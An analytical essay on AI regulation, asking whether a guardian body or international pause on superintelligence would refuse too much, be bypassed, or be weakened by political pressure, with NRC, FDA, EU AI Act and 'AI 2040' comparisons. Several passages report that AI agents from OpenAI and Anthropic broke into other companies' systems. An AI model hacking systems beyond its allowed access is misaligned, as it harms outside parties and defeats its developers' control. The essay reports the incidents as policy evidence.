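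His examples show that a permanent pause is possible, but they are little help in estimating how likely one is for AI. Few people want to clone a human being and no large industry depends on it, whereas demand for better AI is enormous. In that respect AI is more like recombinant DNA research, though it may face moral opposition as strong as cloning does. People disagree about whether anyone can test AI's dangers as convincingly as biologists tested those of recombinant DNA.

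Some supporters of a pause reply that it would last until there was a consensus either that superintelligence was safe or that the risk was worth taking. A public statement from late 2025, quoted by Scher and colleagues, similarly asked for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Such a pause could end in principle, but how soon it could end in practice depends on how many people have to agree.

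Suppose a council has ten members, each of whom independently consents to a sound proposal 90 percent of the time. The chance that all ten consent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Suppose also that each member consents to an unsound proposal 30 percent of the time.

| Votes needed out of ten | Chance that a sound proposal passes | Chance that an unsound proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 4.7% |
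| 8 | 93% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.0006% |

Ten competent and well-meaning members would thus reject about two-thirds of sound proposals, even if none of them were especially cautious. Requiring only eight votes would prevent most of those rejections.

Unanimity can still be the right rule when wrongly approving a proposal would be catastrophic. If half the proposals are unsound, raising the requirement from eight votes to ten is worthwhile when approving an unsound proposal does more than about 370 times as much harm as refusing a sound one. Someone who thinks an unsound proposal could cause human extinction may well accept that ratio.

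The 35 percent figure is probably too low because it assumes that members vote independently. Real members would read the same evidence and talk to one another, so their votes would tend to agree, and a sound proposal would pass more often. A developer could also reapply, and if members refused at random, a sound proposal would take about three attempts on average to pass. But a government that gains from the ban, perhaps because it is behind in AI, would refuse every time, and under unanimity its vote alone would make the pause permanent.

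Scher and colleagues seem aware of the danger. Their agreement's executive council would initially consist of the United States and China, and they want only a small number of parties to be needed to change the agreement. If both had to consent and each independently did so 90 percent of the time, a sound proposal would pass 81 percent of the time. But two rival governments would then decide for everyone else, and either could have a lasting reason to refuse.

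### The NRC as a model

People who want an AI guardian often look to existing regulators for a design. In 2026 Representative Ro Khanna proposed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a model, and Blake Scholl, the founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, objected. The cost of NuScale's first application shows that NRC review can be expensive, but the NRC and its predecessor licensed more than a hundred reactors, so the agency is a poor example of a regulator that refused everything.

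Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, also begins with the NRC but mainly borrows its structure. He wants a commission of about five members, because a group deliberates more and includes more points of view than a single administrator. It could investigate companies, require reports from them, impose penalties and write rules, subject to court review. He leaves open whether it should license AI models.

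Two of his suggestions would work against blanket refusal. A general duty to consider costs and benefits would make the commission weigh the downsides of delay. A separate power to issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats would let it act quickly without approving every model in advance. Cost-benefit analysis would be difficult, though, because experts disagree so much about the chance of catastrophe that the commission could justify almost any decision by choosing a suitable probability.

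Without licensing, Sunstein's commission would be more likely to fall behind the industry than to stop it, because it would have to make most of its rules through ordinary rulemaking. He would prefer the commission to be independent, but he thinks the Supreme Court's recent decisions make that unlikely. A president who wanted faster AI development could then dismiss commissioners who slowed it down.

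### Where AI differs from reactors and drugs

The possible harm from superintelligence is much greater than in any of the earlier cases. A bad drug may kill thousands of people before the FDA withdraws it, and a reactor accident can ruin a region. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that governments demand strict protection against risks hundreds of times less likely. If that estimate is roughly right, a refusal rate that would be far too high at the FDA could be correct for a guardian deciding on superintelligence. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million will see the same refusals as obstruction. Studying the guardian's procedures could not settle that disagreement, because it is about the size of the risk.

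AI also changes much faster than reactors do. The NRC could take 22 months to review a reactor without making the licence worthless, because the reactor was designed to run for decades. If a new AI model is obsolete within six months, an 18-month review is equivalent to a refusal, even if the guardian eventually approves the model. A licensing guardian that works at the speed of an ordinary agency could therefore end up blocking nearly everything.

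The same speed favours the companies when a guardian has to write rules first. Hashim and colleagues consider time the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so for a year and a half the government could stop a model it considered dangerous but would lack standards telling companies how to get one accepted. Officials might hesitate to use such a blunt power, or they might use it too readily because they had nothing milder.

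Demand also differs. Few utilities still wanted new reactors in the 1980s, but an AI guardian would face pressure from some of the world's richest companies and several armed forces from its first day. That pressure would make it harder to refuse everyone for long, but it could also distort which projects the guardian refuses. Bostrom worries that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian companies to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. The guardian might then reject every civilian application while the most dangerous projects continued.

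Supporters of a halt have a more basic answer, that the guardian is meant to refuse until someone shows superintelligence to be safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo some benefits and might last for decades. If a council rejected every proposal to build superintelligence for 30 years because nobody had solved the safety problem, it would be doing what its members created it to do. One can argue that they gave it the wrong mission, as Bostrom's model implies for people who care only about the living, but that would not show that the council had decayed.

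The agreement would allow better tests of whether the council had become too cautious. People are supposed to keep using existing AI, and medium-sized training runs are supposed to get approval when they pose no danger. If the council began refusing those too, it would be applying the caution meant for superintelligence to activities the agreement was written to protect.

Even that evidence would need careful interpretation, because as algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, then after ten years a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 10²¹, which is below the level at which the draft requires any approval. The council would have to lower its limits about a thousandfold just to keep the same models out of reach. To outsiders, the rules would seem to keep getting stricter, although they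 would block the same models as before. The council would be over-cautious only if it kept lowering the limits faster than the algorithms improved, or left them in place after researchers had learned to make the forbidden systems safe.

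## Whether an obstructive AI guardian would be bypassed or abolished

If an AI guardian came to refuse nearly everything, companies and governments that still wanted the forbidden systems could build them in another country, use them in private, download someone else's, or get an exemption for work done for the state. They could also persuade politicians to repeal the guardian's powers. Most of this was already happening in some form in 2026, when no guardian was refusing much, so there is some evidence of how strong each temptation would be.

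### Building in another country

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese laboratories responded by renting chips in overseas data centres, which let them train models without importing the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

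The laboratories had a lot to gain from renting. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that one laboratory, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. So a government that controls the supply of chips can make it much harder to work abroad, though Washington took four years to close this gap. A guardian in a country without such control could do little to stop companies from leaving.

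Foreign rivals may also refuse to slow down. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that when the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Singer thought Beijing might reconsider if Chinese companies found signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

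Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the rivals would slow down anyway, because they copy so much from American companies. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests making American companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent.

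Suppose the American lead is eight months and American companies slow to half their present speed. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they gain six months a year and catch up in 16 months. If half of their progress comes from copying American work, they slow to three-quarters of their present speed and catch up in 32 months. Reliance on copying would therefore delay them, but a country whose guardian obstructed its own companies for many years would still lose its lead.

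### Using a model without releasing it

A guardian that controls only the release of models leaves companies free to use models they have already built. In April 2026 Anthropic decided its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as the law professor Gadinis (2026) recounts in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Anthropic widened access in July, after the federal government agreed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* describes a gap that grew in 2026 between the best models inside companies and those the public can use.

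Private use is a serious problem for a guardian meant to prevent catastrophe, because companies use their models to build better ones. Kokotajlo guesses that the leading companies use about half of their computing power for research and training. If a guardian blocked their new products and customers lost interest in the old ones, the companies could move the idle chips to research and speed up the work that people fear most. The main restraint is money, since a company that can't sell its best model has to persuade investors to keep paying for the chips.

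European law leaves some room for private use, because the EU's AI Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, the European Commission reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that this includes any test in which an agent breaks into another company's computers.

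If the lawyers are right, a European guardian could refuse every release and still have no authority over the experiments. The American SAFE AI Act would avoid this by putting government evaluators inside the companies.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their AI models' weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the models. The guardian cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so a refusal after publication achieves very little.

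The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American ones, which limits how long a guardian's refusal can matter. If open models are eight months behind and a guardian refuses a new model for two years, people can download something comparable for the last 16 months. The refusal would still leave eight months to fix security flaws, for example, and it might slow the developers who copy the leaders. But a guardian would have to control publication everywhere, or the chips, to keep a capability out of reach for long.

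### Exemptions for the state

Governments often exempt themselves from regulation. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the Energy Department's power to approve its own reactors gave start-ups a way around the NRC, and a president could look for a similar route around an AI guardian.

The temptation to bypass an obstructive guardian would be strong. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* reports that the top recommendation of a commission advising Congress on China was a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race to artificial general intelligence. American AI companies already work closely with the national security agencies, despite a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in 2026. A company whose model the guardian had refused could therefore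 offer it to the military. The guardian would keep its legal powers over civilian AI but have no authority over some of the most dangerous work.

### Repealing the rules

Governments have already cancelled or postponed AI rules that weren't obstructing anybody. President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

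A president can cancel an executive order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes a legislature. Legislatures can still postpone a statute's requirements, as the EU did with a large part of its AI Act. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were mostly due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, so slow rule-writing weakened protection, as it often did at OSHA.

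The EU retreated on only some of its AI rules. Since August the Commission has had the power to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Not every AI rule will collapse as soon as companies complain, but politicians can clearly weaken a guardian that has not become obstructive.

### Whether AI is harder to police than reactors

| | Reactors | Advanced AI |
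|---|---|---|
| Visible facilities | Large plants are hard to hide | Large data centres are hard to hide, but their work is invisible from outside |
| Concentrated supplies | Few suppliers of enriched fuel | Few makers of advanced chips |
| Copying | Each reactor needs its own fuel and construction | Anyone with a model's weights can copy them cheaply |
| Capable states | About 30 countries run power reactors | The United States and China are well ahead |
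| Gain from defecting | Mostly electricity, unless the state wants a bomb | Possibly a decisive economic and military lead |

A guardian could control the training of AI systems more easily than their use. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI progress is in large data centres, so inspectors wouldn't need to search homes for laptops. They would still have to determine whether a data centre was training a forbidden system or answering customers' questions, and Singer notes that the science of verifying such things is young.

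Many people worry that secret projects would make a ban unenforceable, but Kokotajlo points out that anyone who believes this should be even more alarmed about having no ban. If a hidden project with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could probably do so in a few months. His argument doesn't make a ban any easier to enforce.

The biggest difference is the gain from defecting. An unlicensed reactor in Utah did not make the reactors the NRC had licensed less safe, but one AI developer that ignored the guardian could cause the catastrophe the others had slowed down to avoid, or frighten them into racing again. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that agreeing to slow AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

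### A plan to wait until 2040

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published the most detailed proposal for making a delay last. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race, other countries later join them, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this scenario "Plan A" and offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

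Under the deal, each country regulates its own companies and watches what the others are doing, without a worldwide AI guardian. Governments declare their data centres and let foreign inspectors visit. Companies publish almost everything about their research, including continuous logs of their research computers' activity, but not their models' weights. Kokotajlo prefers this openness to monthly audits, because a company could misbehave between audits or fool a few officials. Publication should also make racing ahead less profitable, since competitors could copy each discovery.

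The last safeguard in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's new data centres. Without it, a deal might make things worse if it collapsed. Countries that had kept building data centres for years while holding back research would have far more computing power when they started racing again, and might do a year's work in a month. To make the safeguard work, new chips might be designed to stop working unless the rival government kept sending them a code. Or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that the data centres would be close to the rival and hard to defend.

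Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware for checking compliance would cost several billion dollars, and that it would later add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each data centre. The political obstacles are much larger. His team gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happened, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown would have about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, equivalent to a risk of about 6.7 percent a year. At that rate, only one such deal in eight would survive for 30 years, which matters for anyone who wants a halt lasting decades. The article's author also saw a 20 percent chance that a secret project would overtake the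 public ones. These are informed guesses, since nobody has tried such a deal.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that the plan sets out how governments could punish each other but not how they would try to settle a dispute first. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. No instrument can detect that an AI experiment has become dangerous, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. Either side might also use its power of destruction for another reason, for example because its economy depended less on AI. A member of the team behind the plan replied that even a loosely organised deal would be better than the present race, and that the team would welcome a better procedure.

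Kokotajlo thinks the plan is most likely to fail because national regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the early years. But one episode in the scenario shows how the plan could become over-cautious. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, which would be very valuable. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, and both countries ban it after a heated call between their presidents. If disputes usually ended that way, the stricter government would in effect have a veto over research worldwide.

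### Whether obstruction would backfire

Critics of a strict guardian predict that it would drive AI work to less careful developers and discredit later safeguards. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts part of this, even though its author wants a slowdown. An early or badly run slowdown could use up the public's willingness to accept another one, waste the more careful developers' lead, and leave the world with more chips when the race resumed.

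The author still preferred a crude slowdown to none. The estimated chance of a great future was 95 percent after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 percent after a ten-year slowdown that simply capped computing power without sparing safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown.

A crude slowdown looks worse if it might collapse. Suppose the chance of a great future is 50 percent if the slowdown lasts ten years, 10 percent if it collapses, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The slowdown is then better than no slowdown if its chance of lasting ten years is above 25 percent, because a quarter of 50 plus three-quarters of 10 is 20. On these numbers, someone who expects developers to bypass an obstructive guardian within a few years could reasonably oppose it, while someone who expects it to last should support it. The numbers are one person's guesses, but they show that the prediction of a backlash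 depends mainly on how easily people could escape the guardian.

Making a guardian harder to escape also creates risks. Sastry and Heim (2024) warned that badly designed controls on computing power could reduce privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. The critic of Plan A similarly feared that governments would gain physical access to nearly all use of AI. A guardian that blocked every way around it might last longer, but it would be much more dangerous if the wrong people gained control of it.

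There is hardly any direct evidence that strict AI rules discredit later ones. The closest test came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Members of Congress proposed stronger powers later in the year, so the episode evidently did not deter them. But OpenAI's agents had hacked another company in the meantime, which probably influenced the proposals much more.

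### Whether pressure would weaken the guardian first

The opposite prediction is that commercial and political pressure would weaken a guardian before it could obstruct much. On this view, fear of an over-cautious regulator helps produce a lax one. Optimism about AI had been the main driver of rising share prices over the previous year, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), so a guardian that refused a major model could cost millions of investors money within hours. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

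The White House's response to that summer's hacking incidents fits this prediction well. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

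The administration had also created a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models but kept the details confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether the review was too strict or too lax. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the administration to release the details.

Voluntary promises can become firmer. In December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). But the accord gives auditors no power to stop a release if they find a problem.

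Even a mild regulator can meet resistance. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to sell in the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

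A 30-day limit would make it hard for such a body to stall. The more likely danger is that reviewers would rush difficult decisions, as they did under the FDA's deadlines. The three experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations also worried about funding, comparing the proposal to the credit-rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it and Congress has passed the laws it enforces.

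Gadinis prefers an independent board that would write safety standards, with auditors checking compliance. Since presidents can now dismiss the heads of almost any federal agency, he thinks an AI agency would do what the White House wanted. His model is international accounting, where a private body began setting standards in 1973 and took until 2001 to become independent of the industry. But it became independent because the US securities regulator would not otherwise recognise its rules, so his own example needed a strong government agency.

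Fear of over-caution is only one cause of this weakness, though it was certainly among the reasons people gave. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". According to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House's proposed policy would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws. But companies that want to avoid regulation have a strong incentive to warn that it will be excessive, whether or not they believe it. Gadinis's objection to an agency is about presidential control, which could make the agency too lax as easily as too cautious.

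Public opinion, however, favors more caution. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI down. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools that could slow automated AI research. Illinois has passed a law that will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors.

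Regulation could also start out lax and become over-cautious later. The thalidomide story revived a failing drug bill, and Congress passed it within months. If a serious AI accident happened while the rules were still voluntary, Congress might create a guardian just as quickly and give it a very strict mandate before anyone had worked out how a safe system could satisfy it.
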